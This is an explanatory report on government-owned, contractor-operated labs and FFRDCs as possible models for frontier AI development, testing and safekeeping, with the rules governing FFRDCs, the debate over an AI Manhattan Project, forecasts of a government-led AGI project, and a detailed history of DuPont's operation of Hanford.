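# Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated Labs and FFRDCs as Templates for Frontier AI

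## What government-owned, contractor-operated labs and FFRDCs are

At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) lab, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and runs the work. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that has a long-term relationship with one federal agency and is run by a contractor under special rules on access, independence and competition. Los Alamos, the New Mexico lab that designed the first atomic bombs, is both. A government could use either form to help build or check frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, without having its own civil servants do the work.

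The sponsor is the federal agency that funds such a lab and sets its mission. The operator is the company, university, nonprofit or consortium that runs it. At Los Alamos, the sponsor is the Department of Energy (DOE), acting through its weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research nonprofit Battelle, has operated the lab since 2018.

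The arrangement goes back to the wartime Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview* (2021), the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material but also needed the skills of academic scientists and industrial firms. It settled on a flexible agreement under which outsiders ran plants and labs that it owned. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry".

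The modern version is the management and operating (M&O) contract, under which an operator runs a DOE site at the government's expense. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.601 Definition* (2026) defines it as an agreement to operate, maintain or support, for the government, a government-owned or government-controlled research, production or testing establishment that mainly serves the agency's major programmes. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations.

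### Who owns it, who works for whom, who decides

Three questions are enough to place almost any lab: who owns the assets, who employs the staff, and who sets the mission.

| Institution | Who owns the assets? | Who employs the staff? | Who sets the mission? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos today | Federal government | Triad National Security | DOE, through NNSA | GOCO and FFRDC |
| Hanford in wartime (plutonium production) | Federal government | DuPont, a chemical company | The Army's Manhattan Project | GOCO only |
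| RAND (policy research) | RAND, a private nonprofit | RAND | Federal sponsors, for the work of its four FFRDCs | Operator of FFRDCs |
| MITRE (systems engineering) | MITRE, a private nonprofit | MITRE | Federal sponsors, for the work of its six FFRDCs | Operator of FFRDCs |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Federal government | Federal government, with support contractors | DOE | Government-run lab |
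| An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic | The company, which also rents computing from others | The company | Its own board and managers | Neither |

According to Anderson's *Director's Corner*, 16 of the 17 DOE national laboratories are GOCOs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government both owns and operates. Most federal labs, however, are government-operated, according to Jefferson Lab's *DOE Overview*.

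RAND and MITRE are the most instructive rows for AI because they show that the federal government can direct a lab's mission without owning the lab. Their sponsors don't own the organisations or their offices, or employ their researchers, but they do decide what the FFRDCs are for. An AI company differs from every other row in who decides its purpose. A federal customer can buy its services and write conditions into the purchase, but the company's leadership decides what to build.

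A facility can be both a GOCO and an FFRDC. GOCO describes who owns the facility and who employs its staff, while FFRDC is a legal status that a sponsoring agency confers. All 16 of DOE's contractor-operated national labs are both. Hanford, a plutonium factory, was only a GOCO. The government did not adopt the name FFRDC until 1967, and such a factory would fit the category badly even now, since the current rules bar an FFRDC from quantity production unless Congress authorises it. RAND and MITRE are private nonprofits that operate FFRDCs, including RAND's Project Air Force and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, but they are not FFRDCs themselves.

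Official writers have also confused FFRDCs with GOCOs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) defined FFRDCs as a special type of GOCO. The May 2026 edition (Gallo, 2026) calls them only "contractor-operated", which is safer wording. An old list of American labs on the website of AIST, a Japanese research institute, labels the Aerospace Corporation's FFRDC "COCO", or contractor-owned and contractor-operated. The confusion probably comes from the 1967 criteria, which required most or all of a centre's facilities to be either federal property or paid for under the federal contract. The present rules contain no ownership test, so an agency could sponsor an FFRDC for AI without first owning a data centre.

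### The rules for FFRDCs

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets out the rules in section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. They first require an FFRDC to meet a special, lasting research need that "cannot be met as effectively" by the government's own staff or existing contractors. A sponsor has to show only that existing agencies and contractors would do the work less well, not that nobody else could do it.

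Critics doubt that every centre would pass. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2016 that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services that had once come only from FFRDCs. But the board also saw sound reasons to keep using FFRDCs in many cases, such as to avoid conflicts of interest and to handle companies' confidential information.

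An FFRDC gets access beyond an ordinary contractor's to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to federal employees, equipment and property. Because of this access, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage), and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not compete with other firms for federal contracts, except for the contract to operate an FFRDC, because it can see those firms' secret designs and advises the government on what to buy. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector does not offer what they need.

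MITRE's primer *FFRDCs* treats the bar on competition as the defining feature of the form. MITRE operates under that rule and has an interest in presenting it well, but its reasoning holds up. Most commercial firms would find the restriction intolerable, which is largely why nonprofits run the great majority of centres. The regulation permits an industrial firm to operate one if the centre is autonomous or a clearly separate unit of the parent, but the Department of Defense accepts only nonprofit operators.

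The bar applies only to the FFRDC itself, so other divisions of its parent organisation may still bid for federal work. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) also lets three of the department's research labs, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, respond to solicitations for programmes that promote research or technology transfer.

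An agreement between a sponsor and its centre lasts at most five years. The sponsor may renew it for up to five more after reviewing whether the need persists, whether other sources could meet it and how well the centre has performed. In practice, the limit serves as a date for review, and the relationship can last for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has run under the same contract since 1964, and RAND has operated Project Air Force since 1946. The regulation encourages these long relationships on the theory that continuity attracts good people.

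To create an FFRDC, the sponsoring agency must check the alternatives, give public notice, inform the White House science office, define the mission clearly enough to separate the centre's work from everyone else's, and get the approval of the agency's head. It must also have enough expertise of its own to judge what the centre produces, a requirement that is hard to meet in AI because few experts work for the government. Every year since 1993, Gallo notes, Congress has used the Defense Department's appropriations bill to bar it from establishing new FFRDCs. An AI centre under that department would need Congress to lift the bar or an existing FFRDC to take on the work.

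The government is rewriting the regulation, following a 2025 executive order to cut federal purchasing rules down to essentials. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, moves the FFRDC rules from section 35.017 to a separate subpart, 35.401 to 35.409. It keeps the need test, special access, independence, the bar on competition and the five-year term. Most of the differences are plainer wording, as the marked-up Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) shows.

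The old policy stated that it was "not the Government's intent" for a centre to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, while the new one states that centres "must not". This change is smaller than it seems, because the old rules already required either the sponsoring agreement or the agency's own policies to ban competing. The new policy also drops for-profit organisations from its examples of bodies, other than the sponsor, whose work an agreement might allow an FFRDC to accept. Since these are only examples, an AI company could presumably still pay an FFRDC for testing if the agreement allowed it.

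The new text is already in force for most purposes. The Defense Department has used it since 1 February 2026, and nearly all agencies have adopted the interim versions, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council in charge of the regulation published the formal proposal for this part on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final rule.

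### Types and size

The government sorts FFRDCs into three types. Research and development laboratories, such as Los Alamos, develop and prototype new technology. Study and analysis centres, such as Project Air Force, give independent advice on policy and strategy. System engineering and integration centres, such as the one the Aerospace Corporation runs, help an agency specify, choose and test complex systems that other companies build.

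As of February 2026, by Gallo's count, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centres: 26 laboratories, 10 study and analysis centres and 5 engineering centres. Together they performed over $31 billion of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, or 17% of the total, up from 5% in fiscal year 1953. The number of centres has fallen from a peak of 74 in 1969, so the system now consists of fewer and much larger institutions. Their work has also moved closer to application, with basic research falling from 38% of it in fiscal year 2007 to 21% in 2024.

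Spending varies widely between centres. Gallo's figures for each centre add up to about $27 billion for the 26 laboratories and less than $1 billion for the 10 study and analysis centres. DOE's 16 labs account for more than two thirds of the total. Los Alamos spent $3.9 billion, nearly 17 times as much as RAND's four centres combined. "An FFRDC for AI" could therefore mean a few hundred analysts or an industrial-scale laboratory, and a proposal is hard to judge unless it specifies which.

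The Defense Department sponsors all 15 university affiliated research centers. Like FFRDCs, these centers have long-term ties to their sponsor, but they must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for other work.

### Why the form comes up for AI

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.604 Identifying management and operating contracts* (2026) lists three reasons for using government facilities, which are national defence, the needs of the agency's mission, and private enterprise being "unable or unwilling to use its own facilities for the work". The third applied to the plutonium work that produced the GOCO lab, because in 1942 no company had a plutonium plant or a commercial reason to build one. Frontier AI is far from that case because private firms are both able and willing to do the work. They hold the leading models, own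 or rent the chips that train and run them, and employ most of the people who know how to build them.

A government that wants frontier AI to serve a public mission therefore starts with little of what it needs. It can buy chips and put up buildings. Getting a model is harder because the developer controls the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Recruiting people may be hardest of all, and the main attraction of the contractor-operated form is that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to the contractor's employees. The government can own the site and direct the work while the contractor recruits engineers on terms closer to those of the market.

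Whether that bargain would hold for AI depends on three tests. Mission control is the power to decide what a lab works on, when work starts and stops, and who may use the result. Security is the ability to protect model weights, research and sensitive data from thieves and spies, including any on the staff. Talent is the ability to hire and keep people who could work for a leading AI company instead. Meeting one test can make another harder to meet. Tight security can drive away good researchers, and an operator with enough freedom to recruit them may also have enough freedom to steer the work.

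## Deciding what a government-sponsored AI lab would be for

A sponsor has to choose a lab's mission before it can judge how well an operator would handle control, security or talent. Proposals for a government AI lab usually give it one or more of four jobs: building frontier models, housing and guarding models built elsewhere, applying AI to public science, and testing models or advising the government. An argument for one job often doesn't support the others. For example, the Department of Energy's long record of keeping nuclear secrets is a good reason to let a national lab store dangerous model weights, but it is almost no evidence that the lab could train a better model than OpenAI.

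The entry test for FFRDCs, which is whether existing public or private bodies could meet the need as effectively, helps to separate the jobs. A sponsor can't always avoid the test by giving the work to a lab it already has, because the conditions in *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* also apply to any change in a centre's basic purpose. This test doesn't apply to a GOCO without FFRDC status, but it is still worth applying before the government spends the money.

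### Science, testing and safekeeping

Applying AI to public science is the easiest job to justify, though it probably needs no new lab. Daniel Poneman's *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024) argued for using the existing ones. Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, rejected a simple Manhattan Project for AI because private firms hold most of the money, talent and intellectual property. He thought the institutions descended from the wartime project could still help. DOE had a science budget of $8 billion a year, three of the world's fastest supercomputers and the specialists to run them, and its contractors had decades of experience handling secrets.

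Those labs are an existing source, so it would be hard to show that a new FFRDC is needed for AI in science. The Genesis Mission, which DOE began in November 2025 to combine AI, supercomputers and national laboratory data, relies on them. Their weakness is speed. Poneman pointed out that DOE had traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD were moving to a new AI chip every year, and concluded that the labs would have to adopt private technology to stay current.

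Testing fits the special features of an FFRDC more closely. A tester may need to see unreleased models, companies' private data and classified information about weapons, and it should not profit from the result. An AI company can't credibly test its rivals' models. Poneman described a similar arrangement at the Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing companies develop nuclear reactors and uses separate teams and confidentiality agreements to protect each company's designs. The main doubt about a new testing FFRDC is whether the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre could do the job as well if it had enough specialists and the same access.

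The case for guarding models depends on who might steal them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had reached level three on RAND's five-level security scale, which would probably stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cited RAND for the point that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Companies may have improved their security since 2024, but a foreign intelligence service is still much harder to stop than a criminal gang.

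However, the government could help without a lab of its own, for example by having an intelligence agency advise a company on securing its data centre. A government lab also protects only the copy of a model it holds, so if the company keeps running the same model for customers elsewhere, a thief could steal it from there. The case for a government lab is clearest for models that nobody plans to sell widely, such as one too dangerous to release or a version trained on classified data.

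### Why building is the hardest case

Companies already build frontier models, so a sponsor that simply wants a powerful model cannot show that it needs a new lab. It could define a narrower need, such as a model whose training the government can halt, one trained on secrets that no company may hold, or one whose developers feel no pressure to release it before a rival does. The sponsor would still have to explain why a contract or a law could not get the same thing from an existing company. A company can set up a unit of staff with security clearances, and Congress could give an agency the power to stop a training run.

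Belfield's paper ranks three ways of developing advanced AI (private companies, a single national project, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies) on seven qualities. The national project comes first only on security, because a state can impose strict controls on staff, buildings and networks. It comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. Other countries might fear such a project, and the government running it could use the model to undermine democracy at home. Private companies come last on legitimacy, security and safety, but first on feasibility, since they already exist.

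The rankings are one researcher's judgements, and a reader could order several of them differently. For example, a government might be more willing to delay a release for safety than Belfield expects. Even so, the rankings suggest that the best argument for a government-built model is security, which is also the main argument for the far less expensive guarding job.

Other FFRDC rules also make it harder for a lab to build a model. FFRDCs are barred from competing with private firms, and a general-purpose model would overlap with much of what AI companies sell to federal agencies. A lab could probably build one for its sponsor's own mission, but it would have trouble offering the model across the government as a cheaper chatbot. It would also have to keep up with commercial models, which could overtake its own long before the sponsor's five-year review.

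### The argument over a new Manhattan Project

The best-known calls for the state to lead AI development date from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IV. The Project* that "no startup can handle superintelligence." He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at all mental tasks.

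That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered* quotes the commission's proposed steps. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority for orders. Neither step requires a government lab. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* likewise uses the Manhattan Project name for an effort to mobilise public and private talent, with long contracts for leading AI companies.

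Supporters of a real state project can point to scale, secrecy and unified direction. Scale is now the weakest of these arguments. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each peaked at 0.4% of national output, or about $100 billion a year today. When the article was published, Stargate, a single private data-centre venture, had investment commitments of roughly the same amount per year.

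The argument from secrecy depends on what AGI turns out to be. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that governments would fight to lock others out of a single system that could serve as both oracle and army. But if AGI is more like "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. The present market looks more like the second case. However, Anthropic warned this year that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release, which suggests the first case and set off new talk of nationalisation.

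Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He mainly argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition is better at discovering what works. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is serious for a state project that replaces private developers, but much weaker for a lab that only tests or guards models. The regulation he prefers may also need a competent public tester.

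CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, raises another objection to the analogy, arguing that AI has no clear endpoint like a working bomb or a moon landing. A lab that builds models would therefore have to keep paying for expensive new ones for as long as it wanted to stay at the frontier. FFRDCs are designed to meet long-term needs, so one could sustain this work better than a crash programme could, but only if Congress kept funding it.

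In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) gives the role of private profit and finance as one reason to stop comparing today's AI boom to the Manhattan Project. Winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, Tooze argues, whereas stopping the AI boom might. This could also be an argument for public development, because a government lab has no share price to protect and its sponsor could pause it with less financial disruption.

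The wartime precedent gives little reason to expect that a sponsor would pause the lab's work. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the bomb's builders wrongly thought they were in a race and rushed unnecessarily. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a centralised project is desirable, proposes a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Such a board would be in a difficult position at a lab with the mission the commission proposed, because every pause would count as falling behind.

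Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. A US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can release a model that others might use to harm millions. But moving development into a government lab could just transfer the decision from a chief executive to a president. An article in Lawfare warns that secret, centralised development would concentrate power and deepen public suspicion of AI. To address these concerns, a government project would need checks on its own leaders, which secrecy makes harder to apply.

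Schneier and Sanders (2026) make the newest argument for public labs in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Their argument is based on the possibility that the two companies will never make enough money, rather than on a race. Frontier models are expensive and lose their value within months, while open competitors give away models that are only a little behind. If the companies fail, they want the government to run the companies' research and product development like national labs, and their computing as a regulated utility. The labs would produce open models, use properly licensed training data and take no money from advertisers.

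Schneier and Sanders's premise that free models are nearly as good makes the entry test harder to pass, because existing sources would already meet most of the need. The case for the new labs would have to rest on the public qualities that free models lack, and the labs might be able to provide those without matching the frontier. Schneier and Sanders would also put staff on civil-service pay, which gives up the main hiring advantage of a contractor-operated lab. As of early December 2026, neither company had failed, so the condition for their proposal had not been met.

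### How likely is a government-led project?

Belfield expected the US government to prefer a partnership to a purely state-run project. Investors were already willing to put tens of billions of dollars into frontier AI, and a few companies, many of them in allied countries, held most of the chips and expertise. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025 that tested such expectations with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a DOE national lab and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

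The organisers asked about the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. More exactly, it would multiply by ten the progress of leading teams that work on algorithms and new model designs. They counted a project as government-led only if the government did two things:

- It decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
- It acquired the final model, and could therefore decide how to use its own copy.

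The definition is strict and close to what mission control means for a lab. If the president could halt a company's training run but the government never received the model, the project would not count as government-led. It also would not count if a law made the company hand over a copy after training but gave the government no say during it. In a government-led project, the company could still keep its own copy and make the daily technical decisions.

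Participants first made forecasts alone, then saw one another's reasoning, along with data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects in that data but only 23% of the AI developments. After a discussion, they gave their final answers.

On average, they put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, assuming that someone in the United States built such a system first, by the end of 2035. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Policy experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. The participants also divided the total among five forms:

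| Form of project | Average forecast | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs in a consortium | 14% | It avoids picking one winning company | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% | Companies already want to build it and would welcome the money | The government would have to pick a winner |
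| One government lab does the whole project | 4% | It could hire researchers if the government banned private AGI work | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing |
| The government nationalises a project midway and finishes it in its own lab | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt quick action | Politics is against it, and staff might resign |
| The government legally compels one company to build the system | 3% | A military rival might make a sudden advance | Companies are already trying to build it |

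The organisers counted Lawrence Livermore, a DOE weapons lab that a contractor runs, as a government lab. A GOCO could therefore do the whole project, which is the 4% outcome, finish one that the government had nationalised, or join a consortium. These three outcomes have a combined chance of 22%, which is an upper limit for GOCO involvement because a consortium could also consist entirely of private labs.

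The remaining 66% includes both private development without government involvement and cases where the government buys or takes the model once it exists, which three participants thought more likely than a government-led project. Four thought the government would prefer a supporting role, and four thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government could act. Three cited national security as a reason to expect a government-led project, especially the possibility that China might catch up. If such a project did succeed, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

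These numbers are best read as a summary of informed opinion in 2025. Eleven people is a small group, and the discussion barely changed their minds. Their initial forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. The historical data led most of them to raise their forecasts, but only a little. The organisers' model gave 59% when it weighted its five categories of past innovation equally, much higher than the group's final answer. The organisers warned that the true uncertainty could be wider than the stated interval. Several participants also thought the government might care more about a later, more dramatic advance than about faster AI research.

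Since the workshop, the government has moved towards closer involvement in AI without taking over its development. The White House has linked the Genesis Mission directly to the Manhattan Project (Tooze, Caixin, 2026), but the programme's purpose is to apply AI to science. In June 2026 Thierer cited reports that senior administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about equity stakes or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Shares alone would not meet the workshop's definition, because the government would also need to control training and have a copy of the model. Half ownership would also fall just short of the organisers' threshold for a government lab, which was majority ownership or a majority of the managers or board.

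## Choosing an industrial operator: DuPont at Hanford

In the autumn of 1942 the US Army set out to build a factory for plutonium, an artificial element that could fuel an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who took over the Manhattan Project that September, had to find an operator for a plant that nobody knew how to build. Even a year later, with construction under way, only about four millionths of a pound of plutonium had been made, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a description of the plant and its dangers that the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont all agreed to.

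The physicists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory who had conceived the process offered to design and build the plant themselves. In a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), Groves recalled several of them telling him that October that they needed only 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen to do so. The construction workforce eventually peaked at 45,000. The physicists proposed to hand the finished plant to a company or perhaps the civil service to run.

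Groves wanted one firm to handle design, construction and operation, and he thought only DuPont could do all three. Unusually, the company designed and built its own factories. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, during the First World War it had built a plant in Tennessee that could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, along with a town for 30,000 workers. Like every other American industrial firm, it had no experience of nuclear physics.

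DuPont was reluctant when Groves asked it on 31 October to take on the full-scale plutonium effort. It had lent chemical engineers to Chicago that summer without learning what they would work on, and in early October it had agreed to help design a pilot plant for separating plutonium. After its engineers visited Chicago, the company told Groves that regular production might begin in 1945 if every favourable assumption held, but that the odds were poor. It also suggested that the government first compare plutonium with the other ways of making bomb material. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, later likened the assignment to "perpetual motion".

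Groves appealed to DuPont's patriotism, saying that President Roosevelt considered the work vital and that the outcome of the war might depend on it. On 2 December Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont manager who dealt with the Chicago scientists, watched the physicist Enrico Fermi run the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December. Its directors had approved the project without reading the papers explaining it, which lay face down in front of them. Groves admired this as patriotism, but it also meant that the board could do little to supervise the work, so DuPont had to rely on the contract for protection.

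### What DuPont asked for and why

The government agreed to repay all of DuPont's costs and losses. A fixed price would have been a guess, because DuPont had to estimate the cost before it had finished the designs or even its study of the process. Repayment included an allowance for a share of the company's general overheads. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account by the physicist Henry Smyth, notes that DuPont had to return any part of this allowance it didn't spend, so the company couldn't easily use the allowance to hide a profit.

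DuPont also kept its own pay scales, which were 1.5 to 2.5 times what government technicians and engineers or university staff earned for similar work. Without that concession, it would have had to ask its best managers to give up salary, rank and benefits when they could serve the war effort just as well in their existing jobs.

DuPont limited its fee to one dollar to protect its reputation. It had made 40% of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War, and critics afterwards called it one of the "merchants of death". It did not want to be accused of war profiteering again, so it refused any profit. The contract included a dollar only because the lawyers needed a fee of some kind. According to Groves's memoir, as quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025), the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, but its auditors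 then objected that the contract had not run its full term and asked for 33 cents back.

DuPont gave up patent rights as well as accepting a fee of only one dollar, which made its claim not to seek profit believable. Under the contract, all patent rights went to the government, which could then pass the technology to any later operator. If DuPont had kept them, it could have profited greatly from owning the basic inventions of a new industry. Some of the Chicago scientists suspected that this was its aim, and Eugene Wigner, who led the group designing the production reactor, accused it of trying to monopolise the field.

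Indemnity was the most important term, because an accident could have destroyed the company. According to the 1943 memorandum, if the cooling water stopped and the safety devices failed, water in the central tubes would boil within three seconds. The reactor might then burst and release a cloud of radioactive smoke that would kill or injure people until the wind diluted it. Groves said no insurer could cover this because nobody knew what the hazards were, how likely they were, when injuries would appear, or how far the damage might spread. Insurers would also have had to share the details with many others to spread the risk, which would have given away the secret.

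So the government accepted responsibility for all of it, including the consequences of DuPont's judgement and its employees' mistakes. Roosevelt initialled his approval. For smaller claims, the government set up a fund that DuPont would hold for many years, since radiation injuries might take that long to appear. Groves was thinking of the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War and became ill long afterwards.

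The last term let DuPont leave nine months after the war ended. Carpenter did not want the company to stay in the atomic weapons business permanently, and the work would take technical staff it was already short of. Groves accepted the term to get a firm that could do the job. As a result, the government needed a new operator for its plant within a year of victory.

### Physicists and engineers

Under the memorandum, the University of Chicago did the research and DuPont turned the results into a working plant. DuPont recommended equipment and designs, the university had to agree to every major technical decision, and the government gave final approval. So although the indemnity covered the cost of DuPont's errors, DuPont could not make the largest decisions alone.

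The two groups disagreed about who should lead. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston 2011) shows that the laboratory had placed its engineers below the physicists and that the early plans alarmed DuPont's visitors. In one design, the reactor would run for about a month, cool for a week or two, and then be taken apart by remote control. A circular saw would cut open its metal jacket, and suction cups on a crane would lift out the graphite blocks. DuPont wanted a plant that could run continuously, with workers replacing the fuel without taking the structure apart.

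The engineers were also more cautious about where to build. When Greenewalt and a colleague reviewed the site for the pilot reactor, near Chicago, they learned that a bad accident could spread lethal radiation for five miles, and 8,750 people lived within that distance. DuPont moved the reactor to Tennessee. This dismayed Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, who thought the original site was safe.

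But the physicists were right about some engineering questions. DuPont first chose to cool the production reactors with helium, while Wigner's group argued for water. DuPont adopted Wigner's design in February 1943, and Wigner complained that the company had wasted two months. Fermi and Wigner also thought that the engineers insisted on needlessly exact measurements. An outside reviewer Groves brought in found that DuPont had already relaxed its standards in several places, and told the company to look for others.

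By August 1943 the quarrel had become so bad that Groves ordered hearings, nominally about whether to develop a second type of reactor, moderated by heavy water. Wigner and his colleagues used the hearings to air their complaints. The committee praised DuPont but recommended an ambitious heavy-water programme under another contractor. Groves approved only a small experimental reactor, which kept DuPont's effort on one design. Neither the scientists nor DuPont could have settled the dispute alone. The arrangement worked because the sponsor understood the dispute well enough to decide it and had the authority to enforce the decision.

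The work then went quickly, and the three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in September 1944 (B), December 1944 (D) and February 1945 (F). The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the Manhattan Project, recorded that recruiters interviewed about 262,000 people for construction at Hanford and hired 94,307. So many left that the site employed far fewer than that at any one time. For comparison, employment on the entire project peaked at 125,310, according to Nuclear Secrecy (2013), a historian's blog. DuPont's part of the project cost about half a billion dollars.

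### The xenon episode

Operators started the chain reaction in B Reactor on 26 September 1944 and began raising the power in steps. At about 9 megawatts, out of a planned 250, the reaction weakened and then stopped. The reactor could run again after a wait, but on 28 September the reaction stopped in the same way.

The staff checked for leaks of water, helium and the boron solution in the safety system, and found none that explained the pattern. The timing suggested a radioactive substance that built up while the reactor ran and decayed after it stopped. By 3 October they had identified it as xenon-135, a product of splitting uranium atoms. A chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons very strongly. About half of it decays in nine hours, so the reactor recovered after a shutdown. The physicist Walter Zinn confirmed the effect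 on 3 October in an experimental reactor near Chicago.

The remedy was to load more uranium, so that the reaction would produce enough neutrons to sustain itself despite those the xenon absorbed. The reactor had room for more because Greenewalt had insisted on several hundred extra fuel tubes over Chicago's objections. The 1943 memorandum describes a reactor with about 1,500 tubes, but the finished design had 2,004. About 400 of them still lacked water connections, which workers installed that autumn and winter. B reached 124 megawatts at the end of November and its full 250 on 4 February 1945, with 2,002 tubes loaded. Hanford's plutonium went into the test bomb of 16 July and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August.

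DuPont's engineers later cited the episode as proof of the value of caution, and they had a good case, although they had not foreseen xenon in particular. The extra tubes were a safeguard against errors that nobody could yet specify. All three parties knew in 1943 that by-products might "poison" the reactor, and they planned some spare reactivity to deal with it, but they could not predict how strong the effect would be. Temperature changes had masked it in the pilot reactor in Tennessee.

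Such protection can also be a waste. DuPont built a plant to remove minerals from the cooling water at one reactor and units to remove dissolved gases at all three. The government paid for those too, and according to the Manhattan District's design history, also from 1946, neither proved necessary. An operator whose costs are repaid can be generous with safety margins, and its sponsor cannot easily tell beforehand which ones will matter. The best guide in this case was how hard a mistake would be to fix. Running a reactor made its graphite and metal so radioactive that engineers might never be able to modify it, so any spare fuel tubes had to be there from the start. A water-treatment unit would have been much easier to add later.

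### General Electric and the waste

In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a successor. Groves and the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, could not persuade Carpenter to reconsider, but DuPont agreed to stay until October 1946 while Congress set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Groves thought Monsanto, which already ran the Tennessee laboratory, was too small. He preferred General Electric, which was interested in future uses of atomic energy.

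General Electric accepted the job of running Hanford on 28 May 1946, and DuPont withdrew by 1 September. Like DuPont, General Electric asked for full repayment and protection from liability. It also won the right to leave if the coming atomic energy law imposed conditions it considered unacceptable. The government agreed to pay for a laboratory in New York State where General Electric would develop nuclear power. This gave the company a publicly funded start in the nuclear business, whereas DuPont had asked for nothing that could help it enter that business later.

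It also inherited worn-out reactors. By early 1946 their graphite had swollen and begun to bend the tubes that carried the fuel and cooling water. The wartime builders had not designed the reactors for permanent use, and the new operator first had to keep them running while it caught up on deferred maintenance.

The waste lasted much longer. Separating plutonium left a corrosive, radioactive liquid that nobody could safely pour into the river or the ground. The 1943 memorandum projected up to 25 million gallons of it for each year of full operation, to be kept in tanks indefinitely. The liquid contained valuable uranium, but the parties to the memorandum decided against developing a way to recover it because that would have taken effort away from making plutonium. Later operators added waste to the tanks for decades. Today 177 underground tanks at Hanford hold roughly 56 million gallons.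 Dozens have leaked or are suspected of having leaked, and taxpayers are still funding the clean-up.

DuPont's contract is at most a partial explanation for this. The company left in 1946, before most of the waste existed, and it took sudden accidents seriously. It studied how radioactive gases would disperse and how the cooling water might affect fish, and it held that water in basins before returning it to the Columbia River. Reimbursing DuPont's costs also gave it no reason to skimp on waste treatment, since the government would have paid for that too.

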